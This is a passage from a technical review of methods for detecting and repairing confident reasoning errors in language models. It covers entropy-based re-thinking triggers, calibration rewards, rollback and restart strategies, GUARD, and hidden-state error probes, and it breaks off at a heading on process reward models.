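In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several documents, and rewarded only correct answers. The model got 63% right. The average probability of its answer tokens ranked correct answers above wrong ones fairly well (AUROC 0.72), but its expected calibration error was 0.36. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 0.99. A trigger set at 0.9 would then miss most of the errors, although small differences close to 1 still help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues attribute the high probabilities to the model having committed to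 an answer during its reasoning.

Sharma and Chopra make the stronger claim that advanced post-training creates a usable entropy signal. The table gives mean entropies for first attempts at GPQA Diamond in their experiments. The effect size is the difference in mean entropy between wrong and right answers, measured in standard deviations. The AUROC is the value that effect size would imply if entropy were normally distributed in both groups.

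| Model | Right (bits) | Wrong (bits) | Effect size | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.576 | 0.728 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.864 | 1.025 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.403 | 0.558 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.242 | 0.255 | 0.19 | 0.55 |

They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, and say the Llama model lacked the advanced form of it. But the models also differ in family, size and writing style, and the Qwen3 model is also instruction-tuned. Llama has the lowest entropy of the four, so its later training may equally have removed a signal it once had. A fair test would compare one model before and after reinforcement learning on the same questions. Jin and colleagues came closer to that, and their result suggests the opposite.

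The two results could both be right if reasoning models express doubt in their text. Guan and colleagues found that average entropy mostly reflects transition words such as "wait" and "but". Training that encourages a model to check its work may lead it to write more of these words on problems it gets wrong. Average entropy over the whole trace would then separate right from wrong answers even if the model were nearly certain at the step where it made the mistake. This is an inference that neither group tested.

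### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues also tried to train a better signal. In their method, RLCR, the model writes its reasoning and answer, then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. With y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = y − (q − y)²

The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.36 when it states 0.6 and 0.20 when it states 1. Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

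With a logarithmic penalty, the model could do better by answering wrongly on purpose. The 60% answer would have an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073, while a wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty can't exceed 1.

The results for stated confidence were as follows. The last two columns average six datasets that weren't part of the training:

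| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | AUROC, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR made it useful for this with almost no loss of accuracy. Much of this improvement carried over to other tasks, though calibration on them was still mediocre.

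RLCR doesn't aim to change token entropy, so it wouldn't necessarily improve an entropy trigger. A designer could instead start the re-thinking when the model's stated confidence is low. This trigger uses extra tokens and can fire only after a complete first attempt. On the training task, the stated confidence was better calibrated than the answer-token probabilities of the model trained only for correctness, but it ranked answers slightly less well (0.69 against 0.72). On the other tasks, it was better calibrated and also ranked answers better (0.68 against 0.60).

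### Rewarding drops in entropy

Another approach changes the entropy itself. *ERR+* starts from the observation that entropy falls more often and more sharply in right traces, and rewards such drops during training. For a trace with T thinking tokens, the score is

ERR = Σ max(Hₜ₋₁ − Hₜ − 0.01, 0) / log(T + 1)

A trace with a right answer receives a reward of 1 + 0.3 × ERR, capped at 1.5, while a wrong answer gets no bonus. A second phase rewards shorter responses. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rose from 63.0% to an average of 66.1% over four runs on five benchmarks. Its mean entropy while thinking fell only from 0.58 to 0.52 nats on grade-school problems, so entropy didn't collapse.

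This reward could also reinforce confident errors. Wrong answers don't earn the bonus, which removes the most obvious route, but two others seem possible. The model can take a wrong step, correct it later and still earn the bonus for settling on that step. *ERR+* acknowledges that a drop in entropy doesn't always mark a correct step. The model could also learn to settle quickly on the easy training problems, 85% of which it already solved, and then do the same on harder ones where its first approach is wrong. Both routes are inferences. *ERR+* found no sign that the model was inflating its score with artificial swings in entropy, but that check doesn't measure confidence in wrong answers.

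The bonus may also have had less effect than its description suggests. Before training, the model's traces had 6.5 drops of more than 0.5 nats per 100 thinking tokens. At that rate, a 1,000-token trace would have 65 drops totaling more than 32 nats, which gives a score of at least 4.7 and a bonus of 1.4, above the maximum of 0.5. With the published settings, nearly every right answer would therefore get the same reward, however much its entropy fell. But the drops became about twice as frequent during the first phase, so the code may scale the score differently.

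### Training models to notice missing information

In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) study questions that have no single right answer because a necessary fact is missing. One asks for the probability that three points lie close together, without specifying how the points are chosen. Models often notice while reasoning that a fact is missing, then make an assumption and answer anyway.

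In their method, Judge-Then-Solve, the model first writes a judgement of whether the question is answerable, and then either solves it or stops. Part of the reward depends on the final response:

| Response | Information missing | Information complete |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains | 1 | −1 |
| Right answer | – | 1 |
| Wrong or unsupported answer | 0 | 0 |

This training rewards models for abstaining when it is justified, unlike the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise. The share of incomplete questions on which the models abstained rose from 18.6% to 88.5% for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 21.1% to 72.4% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Accuracy on complete questions fell from 91.8% to 86.8% for the DeepSeek model and from 97.5% to 93.4% for the Qwen3 model.

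Mean token entropy on incomplete questions rose from 0.36 to 0.63 nats after training. The reward has no entropy term, so the increase was a by-product. In one example that Gu and colleagues examined closely, entropy was high on words that named the missing facts, where a trigger should fire. But the trained models wrote about 350 tokens per incomplete question, while the original ones wrote over 2,600. Yang and colleagues found that entropy tends to fall as a response gets longer, so part of the increase may come from stopping early. The comparison also covers only incomplete questions, and a trigger would need entropy to stay lower on complete ones.

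This training wouldn't directly help with the car wash question, which contains all the information needed to answer it. A model that correctly judged the question answerable would then try to answer it, and might still recommend walking.

### Preference training on near-certain tokens

*Cliff Tokens* tested whether training can shift cliff tokens, the individual tokens at which a solution appears to go wrong. The paper located them in three models' solutions to grade-school problems. At each one, it tried the ten most probable tokens and continued from each 64 times. It then used DPO to train the model to prefer tokens that didn't lower the success probability over the one that did.

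Training on uncertain cliffs lowered the average probability of such tokens on new problems by up to 4.99 percentage points, and training on sampled-off cliffs by up to 2.72. For deterministic cliffs, where the model gives the token a probability above 0.99, the change was at most 0.06 points. Accuracy also improved less with deterministic cliffs, and for Llama-3.1-8B it hardly changed. The researchers conclude that such a strong preference is difficult to overcome.

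Much of the difference comes from how probabilities behave near 1. DPO changes the odds between two tokens. Lowering the log-odds by 0.2 takes a token from 60% to 55.1%, but it takes a token at 99.8% only to 99.76%. The second change is about a hundred times smaller, even though the second token is no more resistant to training.

Most deterministic cliffs are also sampling noise rather than real drops in the success probability, so training on them often discouraged a harmless token in favour of one that was no better. The 0.06-point result is therefore weak evidence about genuine confident errors. Training on those would first require a different method of locating them.

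## Does re-thinking repair the error once the trigger fires?

Often it does not, even when the model re-thinks only wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues provide evidence of this in their comparison of GUARD with other methods. One of these was Reflexion, in which a model criticises its own answer and then tries again. In their version, the program checked each answer against the answer key and started a reflection only if the answer was wrong. Every alarm was therefore justified, and the model never had a chance to spoil a right answer. These are average scores over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and code:

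| Model | Plain decoding | With Reflexion | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 36.2% | 43.8% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.3% | 58.2% | 14% |
| QwQ-32B | 61.8% | 68.9% | 19% |

The last column is the gain divided by the share of wrong answers under plain decoding, so it is approximate. The models are fairly old, and a limit of 10,000 tokens probably cut some attempts short. Still, more than four in five errors remained uncorrected even with perfect detection, so a better trigger could not have fixed them.

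### Where the second attempt starts

After a trigger fires, the model can continue from its current text, roll back to an earlier token, or restart from the question. The best choice depends on where the model went wrong. Suppose a model picks a bad approach to a problem 90% of the time and a good one 10%. The bad approach leads to the right answer in 5% of cases, because the model occasionally notices its mistake, and the good approach leads to it in 80%.

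If the model has picked the bad approach, continuing succeeds 5% of the time. Restarting succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 12.5%. Rolling back to the choice of approach gives the same 12.5% without regenerating the tokens before it. But rolling back only a few lines, to a slip in the calculation, keeps the bad approach, so the chance of success stays near 5%. Rolling back succeeds more often than restarting when the text before the error is better than what the model usually writes, for instance when the model got a difficult step right.

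The experiments below use different models and questions, and none tests all three responses on the same traces, so we can't rank the responses directly by their success rates.

### Continuing with a cue to reconsider

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran the largest test of such cues in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with reinforcement learning and saved 20 versions along the way. Each version answered the 500 problems of MATH-500 eight times at each of four temperatures, for a total of 320,000 first attempts. They then queried the model again with the same settings and an added cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider."

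The cue was part of a second query and did not interrupt the first trace. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro describe this query as the original one with the cue appended, so it is unclear whether the model could see its first attempt. The test is close to continuing from a wrong prefix if it could, and a restart with a hint if not.

Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The published counts also show how many answers changed in each direction, and from these one can work out the share of wrong answers that the second attempt corrected and the share of right answers that it lost:

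| Model and task | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, cryptic crosswords | 9.7% | 10.2% | 7% | 62% |

Three of the four temperatures were above zero, so some answers would have changed on any second run. But a plain second run would have the same expected accuracy as the first, so the cue or the extra context probably caused the overall gains and Llama's drop in accuracy.

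If a is the accuracy of the first attempt, f the share of wrong answers that re-thinking corrects and b the share of right answers that it loses, accuracy changes by

(1 − a) f − a b

which is positive only if a is below f / (f + b). For Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH-500, f and b are almost equal, so the cue helps only if more than about half of the first answers are wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B, the break-even accuracy is 37%. The model started at 44%, so the cue did more harm than good. A trigger can help by keeping right answers out of the second attempt, which lowers a among the answers that get one.

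### Does the cue work better when entropy is high?

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also split the mathematics answers by the average entropy of the first attempt. In the 20% with the highest entropy, accuracy rose by 15.4 points, from 19.7% to 35.1%. In the other 80%, it rose by 5.8 points, from 35.9% to 41.8%. They conclude that uncertainty is a useful gate for reconsideration.

The difference may mostly reflect how many answers were initially wrong. If the model corrected 23% of wrong answers and made 23% of right ones wrong in both groups, the formula would give gains of about 14 and 7 points, close to the actual ones. If so, entropy helps to find wrong answers but doesn't identify which of them are easier to repair.

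Their regressions conflict on whether entropy predicts success on the second attempt. The larger one covers 464,000 pairs of attempts by Qwen2.5-1.5B and adjusts for the problem and for whether the first answer was right. It shows almost no association (an odds ratio of 1.02 per standard deviation of entropy). In a smaller experiment, which used only the final version of the model, a low temperature and three other wordings of the cue, the odds of success were 2.2 to 2.5 times higher for each standard deviation of entropy.

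Sorting by the first attempt's entropy may also exaggerate the gain. An attempt can have high entropy because it happened to go badly, and a second run would then tend to do better even without the cue. Comparing cued and uncued second runs within each entropy group would show how much of the 15.4-point gain is due to the cue.

Even at face value, the split implies that a trigger firing only on the top 20% by entropy would avoid four fifths of the second attempts but miss about 60% of the improvement. The high-entropy group contributes 0.2 × 15.4, or 3.1 points, to the overall gain, and the rest contribute 0.8 × 5.8, or 4.6 points. The cue repaired some errors in lower-entropy answers, so at least some of the errors that a trigger misses are repairable.

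### Changes of mind without a cue

Models also change course unprompted. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro counted a change only if the trace contained an explicit phrase such as "wait", followed by a real change of method, as judged by GPT-4o. By this standard, Qwen2.5-1.5B changed course in 2.6% of its mathematics traces. Those traces were correct 14.4% of the time, compared with 32.7% for the rest. For the older GPT-4o, accuracy was 33.8% with a change of course and 65.8% without one.

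A model is more likely to change course when it is stuck, so the lower accuracy in those traces doesn't show that changing course causes errors. Comparing attempts at the same problem reduced the gap for Qwen2.5-1.5B to about eight points. The model might have done even worse in those traces if it had kept to its first method. The safer conclusion is that a visible change of course doesn't indicate that the model has fixed its mistake.

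Text that looks like reconsideration may also leave the answer unchanged. Scalena and colleagues found that the hedging and rechecking after a model's commitment boundary rarely changed its answer. In the cue experiment, 77% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's wrong mathematics answers were still wrong after the second attempt, although the counts don't show how many were the same wrong answer.

### When "wait" becomes a habit

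GUARD and several other methods insert "Wait" to make a model reconsider. This may do little if the model already writes the word all the time. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked at 6,023 responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The responses averaged 106 words of hesitation or transition, such as "wait", "hmm" and "however", and wrong responses contained twice as many as right ones.

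In the 100 responses that used "wait" most often, the model had given the word a mean probability of 0.88 at the positions where it wrote it. A model that predicts "wait" so strongly is probably following a habit of style more than responding to a mistake. The figure is likely higher than in typical responses, since the sample was chosen for frequent use of the word and includes only the places where the model wrote it.

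The sample may also not match its description. It contains 492 uses of "wait", or about five per response. But "wait" made up 37% of the hesitation words, which implies an average of about 39 uses per response in the whole set, so the 100 responses with the most uses should have far more than five each.

One "wait" also makes another more likely. When Ding, Chen and colleagues inserted the word into 100 responses that had none, the probability of another "wait" rose about a hundredfold over the next 20 tokens. A trigger that inserts the word may therefore set off a series of checks rather than one.

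They then made the model less likely to write hesitation words. Accuracy on MATH500 barely changed at any level of difficulty, and responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter. The share of failures that they attributed to excessive reflection or running out of tokens fell from 86% to 37%. Since overall accuracy was about the same, many of those problems must have failed in another way. For this small model, most of the reconsidering neither repaired nor caused errors.

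### Rolling back past the error

*Cliff Tokens* tests rollback under favourable conditions. In wrong traces with at least one cliff token, where the estimated chance of success drops sharply, Ko and colleagues compared 64 new continuations from just before the first such token with 64 from just after it. The table gives the average success rate of a single continuation:

| Model and questions | Traces | Token removed | Token kept | Token removed, all wrong traces |
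|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM1K | 21 | 60% | 23% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 27 | 54% | 27% | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM1K | 4 | 43% | 28% | 16% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 9 | 45% | 34% | 28% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 3 | 22% | 12% | 4% |

For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems, deleting one token raised the success rate from 23% to 60%. The sample is small, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 23 to 50 points, so the effect is clearly real. The samples for Qwen3-8B are much smaller, and most of that model's cliffs are probably sampling noise.

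These traces were recoverable because of how they were selected. A token can count as a cliff only if the estimated chance of success just before it was at least 18%. At 18% per try, the chance that all 64 tries from before the cliff fail is about three in a million, which explains why every trace in the test reached the right answer at least once.

The last column averages over all wrong traces and counts those without a cliff as failures, so it gives a better idea of how much such a rollback could repair overall. On AIME 2025, this average was at most 7% for any of the seven models, because most wrong traces had no cliff to delete.

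Of the traces with a cliff token, 32.4% ended in the right answer anyway, so rollback was unnecessary there too. The share was 51.5% for Qwen3-8B and 27.6% for the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, which *Cliff Tokens* takes as a possible sign that larger models correct themselves better. False cliffs could produce the same pattern, since a trace whose chance of success never fell has nothing to recover from. When *Cliff Tokens* compared success rates only at every fourth token, about 59% of the cliff tokens fell in blocks with no significant drop from beginning to end. Deleting those tokens would have gained little, whether the drops were noise or the model recovered within four tokens.

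A trigger used in practice would have to choose the rollback point without an answer key or 64 continuations per token. Rolling back too far only adds computation unless it deletes useful work, so the trigger doesn't need to find the exact token.

### How often a valid prefix leads to a right answer

Zhu and colleagues resampled from the last valid paragraph before each error, without selecting traces that had been likely to succeed. About a fifth of the cases recovered, about half never did, and in the rest every continuation was right.

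The share of recovered cases rose with the number of continuations, from 5.1% to 14.3%, then 20.4% and finally 21.4%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 98 cases. A trigger usually gives the model one more attempt, so the early figures are closer to the share of these cases it could repair. A single new sample would be enough for the cases in which every continuation succeeded.

These results look much worse than the 60% in *Cliff Tokens*, but this test was harder because it used a small model and competition problems. Where no continuation succeeded, rolling back further or restarting might have helped if the model had already settled on a bad approach, but this test included neither.

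### Rollback and confident errors

If the model gave the wrong token a high probability, rolling back to just before it will usually produce the same token again. At a probability of 0.9, the model needs ten tries on average to produce a different token. At 0.99, it needs 100 on average, and the chance of getting a different token within 69 tries is only about one half. Under greedy decoding, the model produces the same token every time, apart from numerical noise.

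The program therefore has to change something besides the starting point. It could forbid the token that the model wrote before, or raise the temperature at that position. At a temperature of 2, a split of 0.99 to 0.01 becomes roughly 0.91 to 0.09. But both remedies require knowing which token to change, and entropy does not flag a token the model was nearly certain of. The new token must also lead to a better answer, and a model that can't write "walk" might just write "go on foot".

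### Restarting from the question

Zhu and colleagues tested the simplest form of restart by having the 7B model answer each question four times and taking a majority vote. This raised the average score from 51.3% to 53.4% and token use from 6,000 to 21,800 per question. Voting helps when errors are scattered across different answers, but not when the model gives the same wrong answer most of the time.

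Restarting in a different mode may repair more errors. In HRBench, thinking mode solved at least 36% of the AIME problems that Qwen3.5-9B got wrong in fast mode, while Reflexion corrected about 14% of the 7B model's errors. However, the models and questions were different, and many AIME answers were still wrong after re-thinking.

### What GUARD gains, and from what

GUARD continues from the existing prefix, choosing among three short branches whenever its trigger fires. Zhu and colleagues report these results for the 7B model, again averaged over eight benchmarks:

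| Method | Average score | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Plain decoding | 51.3% | 6,000 |
| Adding "Wait" to prolong the thinking | 53.3% | 6,800 |
| Four attempts and a vote | 53.4% | 21,800 |
| Reflexion with the answer key | 58.2% | 8,600 |
| GUARD | 59.8% | 6,700 |

The smaller and larger models gained about as much, from 36.2% to 45.0% and from 61.8% to 71.3%. (GUARD's pseudocode counts only the chosen branch towards the budget, so its token figures may leave out the text of the two discarded branches.)

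It is surprising that GUARD beats a method that knows which answers are wrong. The ablations, in which the researchers removed one part of GUARD at a time, suggest an explanation:

| Version of GUARD | Average score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 59.8% |
| Without the "Wait," branch | 57.1% |
| Without the "Let me reconsider:" branch | 55.4% |
| Without the greedy branch | 54.3% |
| Without the late-stage rule | 53.0% |

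Without the late-stage rule, which ends the thinking near the end of the token budget, GUARD is only 1.7 points better than plain decoding. Much of the gain therefore seems to depend on making the model answer before it runs out of tokens, which is useful but doesn't repair mistakes in the reasoning.

Two other methods in the comparison support this, and neither tries to find errors. One asks for a concise draft before the full reasoning, and the other forces the thinking to end after a set point. They scored 54.2% and 55.6% while using fewer tokens than plain decoding. The comparison lacks a test of the late-stage rule without branching, which would show how much the branches add once the model finishes on time.

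More than half of the average gain also comes from few questions. The 7B model solved 18 AIME 2024 problems with GUARD and 10 without it, and 11 AIME 2025 problems instead of 8. Since every benchmark counts equally in the average, these 11 extra problems account for about 4.6 of the 8.5 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the gain was 3.1 points.

The ablation results also vary a lot between benchmarks. Removing the "Wait," branch lowered the average but raised the score on GPQA Diamond from 56.6% to 64.7%. Zhu and colleagues compared several settings on the same eight benchmarks and reported the best combination as their main result, so that result, 59.8%, is probably a little high.

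### Does keeping the lowest-entropy branch favour confident errors?

The ablations remove branches but never change GUARD's rule of keeping the branch with the lowest mean entropy, so there is no measurement of how often the rule selects a confident error. A direct test would compare the rule with choosing a branch at random or having a separate model judge the branches, and would count how often each method selects a wrong branch.

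The rule probably favors correct answers on average, since wrong answers tend to have higher mean entropy than right ones. But in the REWIND experiments, this signal was weakest on questions the model rarely got right, where correction is most needed.

When branches are short, this rule is less likely to select one that reconsiders. Suppose a branch uses 20 tokens at 1.5 nats to weigh alternatives and the other 180 at 0.1 nats to work out a better solution. Its mean entropy is 0.24 nats, so the rule prefers a greedy branch that continues the wrong approach at 0.15 nats. With 100-token branches, the reconsidering branch would average 0.38 nats, so the gap would be wider. GUARD scored lower with 100-token branches, at 56.8%, which fits this explanation but may have other causes. Zhu and colleagues didn't try branches longer than 200 tokens.

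Favouring the greedy branch also has a benefit. Removing that branch forces the model to reconsider every time the trigger fires, and this lowered the score by 5.5 points, more than removing either of the other branches. Many of these interruptions presumably came when the model was reasoning correctly, as in the cue experiment, where second attempts turned many right answers into wrong ones. The rule protects correct traces by letting the model continue, but it can't distinguish them from confidently wrong traces.

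The worked examples Zhu and colleagues chose to illustrate GUARD are all cases of hesitation. In a geometry problem, the 1.5B model set up the right equations but abandoned them because the numbers were large. In a physics problem, the 7B model calculated the correct wavelength, 4.49 cm, then rejected it as implausible. In a number theory problem, the 32B model reached the right answer without a proof. GUARD helped each model keep or justify sound work, whereas correcting a confident error requires a model to abandon unsound work.

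The geometry example also shows that GUARD can keep a branch that contains a mistake. The model multiplies 6,084 by 1,269 and gets 7,718,596, but the correct product is 7,720,596. This makes the next number, 10,892,000, too high by 2,000. The model then treats 10,892,000 as the square of 3,300, which is 10,890,000. This second mistake cancels the first, and the model reaches the right answer.

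## What else can detect an error the model is confident about?

An outside check, such as running a program or having a computer verify each line of a proof, is the most reliable way to detect a confident error because its result doesn't depend on how sure any model is, though many questions can't be checked this way. The other methods use repeated answers from the same model, its internal activations, or a second model's judgement, and all of them catch some errors that token entropy misses. But some of their high scores come from recognising hard questions rather than wrong answers, and a second model can make the same mistake as the first.

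### Sampling more answers

Self-consistency measures a model's confidence by how much several sampled answers agree. Thoria and colleagues compared it with the token-level measures they had used to predict failure. Three models, Gemma4-31B and two sizes of Qwen3.5, answered each GPQA Diamond question 15 times. The level of agreement predicted wrong answers with a PR-AUC of about 0.78, compared with about 0.42 for token uncertainty from a single answer.

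Adding token uncertainty to agreement raised the score by 0.026, 0.035 and 0.045 for the three models. None of these gains is statistically significant on its own, and all three would be positive by chance one time in eight. The token measures require no extra sampling for someone who already samples 15 answers, but they may not add much.

Agreement, like semantic entropy, can't reveal an error that the model repeats. Thoria and colleagues point this out for models that commit early to a wrong approach.

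They also tested whether token confidence can identify questions that don't need the extra samples. For Gemma, the majority answer was wrong on 20 of 196 questions, and none of these 20 was among the 30% with the most confident single answers. For the smaller Qwen model, the majority answer was wrong on 24 questions, and two of them were in the most confident 30%. So most errors that survived the vote came with some token uncertainty. But the confidence ranking probably came from a classifier that had learned from failures on the same benchmark, and a simple entropy threshold might do worse.

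### Probes that predict errors

A probe can look for errors in a model's activations, which researchers also call hidden states. The probes of Boppana and colleagues predicted which answer a model would give. An error probe instead learns from traces labelled right or wrong. In its simplest form, it computes

P(error) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the list of numbers in the hidden state, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The model computes h anyway, so the probe needs very little extra computation and can run at any token. It does require access to the model's internals.

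Some of the highest scores come from Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They trained a probe on 100 problems from MATH-500 and tested it on 200 others, using the hidden state at the end of each solution. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B:

| Signal | AUROC | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 0.95 | One pass over the text |
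| Agreement among five answers | 0.82 | Five answers |
| Probability the model gives to its answer being true | 0.72 | One short query |
| Log-probability of the text | 0.68 | None |
| Stated confidence | 0.67 | One short query |

The probe also caught errors in solutions for which the model had stated high confidence. The model's average stated confidence was 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. In 65% of the wrong solutions, the model's stated confidence was at least 4 and the probe put the chance of an error above one half. This makes it plausible that the probe catches low-entropy errors, but doesn't show that it does, because stated confidence can differ from token entropy.

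However, 0.95 is the best case, and the probe scored between 0.72 and 0.85 on the other four models with a separate test set. In a smaller sample of 89 solutions from the same 3-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.80 at the end of the solution and 0.79 after the first step. A classifier given only the words of the first step scored 0.59. Yuan, Su and colleagues conclude that the model detects its errors internally and conceals them. But the hidden state after the first step also contains information about the question, so the probe may have recognised hard problems rather than errors.

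### Do probes detect errors or hard questions?

Comparing several attempts at the same question can show whether a probe detects errors or only difficulty, because the difficulty is the same for every attempt. Yuan, Su and colleagues sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and kept the problems that had both right and wrong solutions. Wrong solutions had higher error scores by 0.55 standard deviations for the 3-billion-parameter model, and by 0.13 to 0.69 across four models. If the scores follow a bell curve, these differences correspond to AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.54 to 0.69. For a DeepSeek reasoning model, wrong solutions had slightly lower error scores, though with only 14 problems this could easily be chance. Probes therefore detect something about individual attempts, but much less than a score of 0.95 suggests.

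The probe was also poor at choosing among solutions to the same problem. With 12 solutions per problem, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 62% when the probe chose the solution, 56% when the choice was random, and 75% with a majority vote. At least one of the 12 solutions was right on 88% of the problems. Yuan, Su and colleagues take this as evidence that the signal can diagnose errors but not fix them. A simpler explanation is that the probe can barely distinguish between solutions to the same problem.

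The same pattern appears in code. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two models write ten programs for each problem and used tests to check which were correct. They trained several kinds of predictor on programs in one language and applied them to programs in another. The predictors' AUROC was 0.67 to 0.81 across all the programs, but only 0.58 to 0.64 among programs for the same problem. They conclude that such predictors are better at finding problems that need checking than at choosing among solutions.

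*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) compared a hidden-state probe with a classifier that used 11 features of the text, such as backtracking frequency and sentence length. Both were tested on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, on hard mathematics problems. The probe scored 0.81 for both models, and the text classifier scored 0.78 and 0.77. The difference is real but smaller than 0.05, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for showing that the probe used information in the hidden states.

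They also had the models continue from different points in each wrong trace, and sorted the traces by how likely the model was to succeed from those points. In near misses, the model still had a reasonable chance from every point they checked. In other traces, it had a chance at first but lost it at a particular step. In the rest, which they call capability gaps, it had almost no chance even when starting from the question alone.

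For Qwen3-8B, the probe missed the error, giving the finished trace at least a 50% chance of being right, in 47% of near misses, 81% of traces that became hopeless at one step, and a similar share of capability gaps. Confident errors probably fall mostly in the last two groups, since nearly all continuations of those traces fail. A higher cutoff would catch more of them but raise more false alarms. A second probe, trained on the success rates of continuations, gave lower scores to the hopeless traces than to the near misses, so the hidden states seem to contain useful information that the first probe didn't extract.

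A trigger would also need a way to determine how far to roll back. The median step at which a trace became hopeless was 70% of the way through for the 4-billion-parameter model and 75% for the larger one. Choosing a late step based on the trace's length located this point at least as well as any single probe Subhnil and colleagues tested.

### A probe for traces that never end

In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) use a probe to predict, from only the first 150 tokens of a trace, whether a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model will finish its reasoning within 10,000 tokens. The probe has an AUC of 0.608 on AIME problems, but this score doesn't measure how well it predicts wrong answers.

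For this model, whether a trace finishes is closely related to whether its answer is right. Of 200 traces, 124 finished, and 90.3% of these were right, compared with 6.6% of the 76 that didn't finish. But the training labels also count the 12 traces that finished with a wrong answer as successes, so the probe is trained to score confident errors of this kind as good outcomes.

The signal is weak even for its intended purpose. The score of 0.608 comes from the best of 28 layers and has a standard deviation of 0.080 across test splits. In a separate comparison at nine positions in the trace, a probe beat a baseline of entropy and repetition measures by 0.035 on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.063).

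### Do probes work on new tasks?

A probe can fail completely when the task changes. Campos and colleagues asked Qwen3-Coder-30B whether each of its programs was correct, then trained a probe to predict whether that judgement was right. The probe scored 0.70 on LiveCodeBench, which has competition-style programming problems. On BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that use software libraries, the same probe scored 0.48, no better than guessing.

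Another probe, trained to predict whether the program itself was correct, did better. Its score fell from 0.84 to 0.66 in the same move to BigCodeBench, but even a probe trained on BigCodeBench scored only 0.69 there. Most of what transferred was the ability to recognise problems the model tends to fail.

A probe trained on a small part of the hidden state can be more robust than one trained on all of it. Campos and colleagues copied parts of the hidden state from one input to another to find a small part that controls the model's verdict, then trained a probe on that part alone. When the programming language changed, this probe scored 0.73 for Qwen3-Coder, compared with 0.67 for a probe on the full hidden state. It showed no reliable advantage for gpt-oss-20b or between benchmarks.

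*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports broader but modest transfer. For each of 25 reasoning tasks, it used a probe to separate what it calls recovering states from failed ones, then tested that probe on the other 24 tasks. The probes beat chance in 587 of the 600 pairings. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.71 between tasks of the same type and 0.65 between tasks of different types. Transfer to and from arithmetic was weaker.

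A probe's high score on mixed data can also mislead. If each type of reasoning comes from a different dataset, the probe may only recognise the dataset's format, as *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) points out. Designers should therefore test a probe on the kind of question it will monitor, and on several attempts at each question.

### Checking ten tokens at a time

*Look Before You Leap* (Kingetsu, Yokoo et al., 2026) uses hidden states without training a probe. Its method targets text with high probability but flawed reasoning. The model drafts four ten-token continuations. For each draft, the program averages the hidden states over the tokens and computes a score from how far, and in what direction, this average moves from layer to layer. It keeps the longest opening stretch whose score passes a threshold. Scoring takes about 12% as long as drafting.

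On sets of 100 questions, Qwen3-8B scored 98.0% on grade-school mathematics, 92.0% on MATH500 and 61.0% on GPQA Diamond. These scores are 0.8, 0.5 and 2.7 points higher than with a vote among four answers, though the first two gains amount to less than one question each. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the vote scored 2.5 and 2.1 points higher.

The scores also don't show that the text the program rejected was wrong. Kingetsu and colleagues set the threshold separately for each benchmark, using prompts without known answers, so that a fixed share of the drafts would pass. If the model gives a wrong token a probability of 0.99, all four drafts will contain it 96% of the time. The program could then avoid the error only if it rejected all four and a later draft happened not to contain that token.

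### Process reward models

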